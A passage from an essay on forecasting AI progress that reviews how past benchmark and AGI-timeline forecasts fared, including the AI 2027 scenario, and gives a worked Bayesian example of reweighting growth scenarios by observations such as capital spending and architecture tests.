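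Panels of forecasters have also been too cautious about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked predictions of the best scores by June 2025 on mathematics problems (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). Domain experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters were further off. No single miss was bad, but all three underestimated progress. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the Mythos result in May was within 20 minutes of that. The writer at 80,000 Hours expects fast progress, but his forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and by his account models had saturated the test in September 2026.

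*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This is a good result for such an aggressive forecast, though the group graded itself and dropped some older predictions from the comparison. The scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects as described.

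The group's dates have also moved a lot. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that improvements to the forecasting model had shifted the group's views more than new evidence about AI had. Some of these improvements corrected plain errors, such as ignoring diminishing returns to software research.

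Other optimistic forecasts were further off. Marcus quotes Elon Musk's 2024 projection that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate scores on particular tests and to expect AI to match people at everything too soon. Time horizons are closer to the first kind of forecast, which is a reason to move a few percentage points from slower inputs to the trend. Moving ten would be too much, because most of these errors came from a period when reasoning training was growing from almost nothing, which can happen only once.

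### What should change the weights

To update the example, a forecaster multiplies each scenario's weight by the estimated probability of an observation in that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the largest companies plan to raise next year's capital spending by less than 30%, which has a 10% chance if the trend holds, 50% if inputs slow and 10% if a new architecture arrives. The products are 0.050, 0.175 and 0.015, which add up to 0.240. The weight on slower inputs rises from 35% to 0.175/0.240, or 73%.

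The probabilities in the table are also illustrative. Each set of three gives the trend first, then slower inputs, then a new architecture.

| Observation | Chance in each scenario | New weights | Expected doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest companies plan less than 30% more capital spending | 10%, 50%, 10% | 21%, 73%, 6% | 6.3 |
| They plan more than 60% more | 60%, 25%, 60% | 63%, 18%, 19% | 8.8 |
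| The best score on the capabilities index rises by less than 8 points in a year | 5%, 40%, 10% | 14%, 78%, 8% | 6.1 |
| In matched tests, a new design's lead over the transformer grows with scale and passes tenfold at 10²⁴ FLOP | 5%, 5%, 40% | 24%, 17%, 59% | 10.1 |
| One company's new flagship model disappoints | 30%, 40%, 30% | 45%, 42%, 13% | 7.7 |

The matched tests would change the forecast most. The disappointing flagship should change it least, even though it would get the most press attention, because it could easily happen in any of the scenarios. An announcement of a "post-transformer" model without matched tests should barely change the scenarios' weights.

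Revenue is a useful addition because it comes from customers and doesn't depend on a benchmark. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he would expect faster progress if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and slower progress if it only doubled.

A forecaster should not give full weight to each of several observations that share a cause. If capital spending falls and chip sales fall six months later, the drop in sales adds little new evidence, and multiplying by both sets of probabilities would make the forecaster far too sure of a slowdown.
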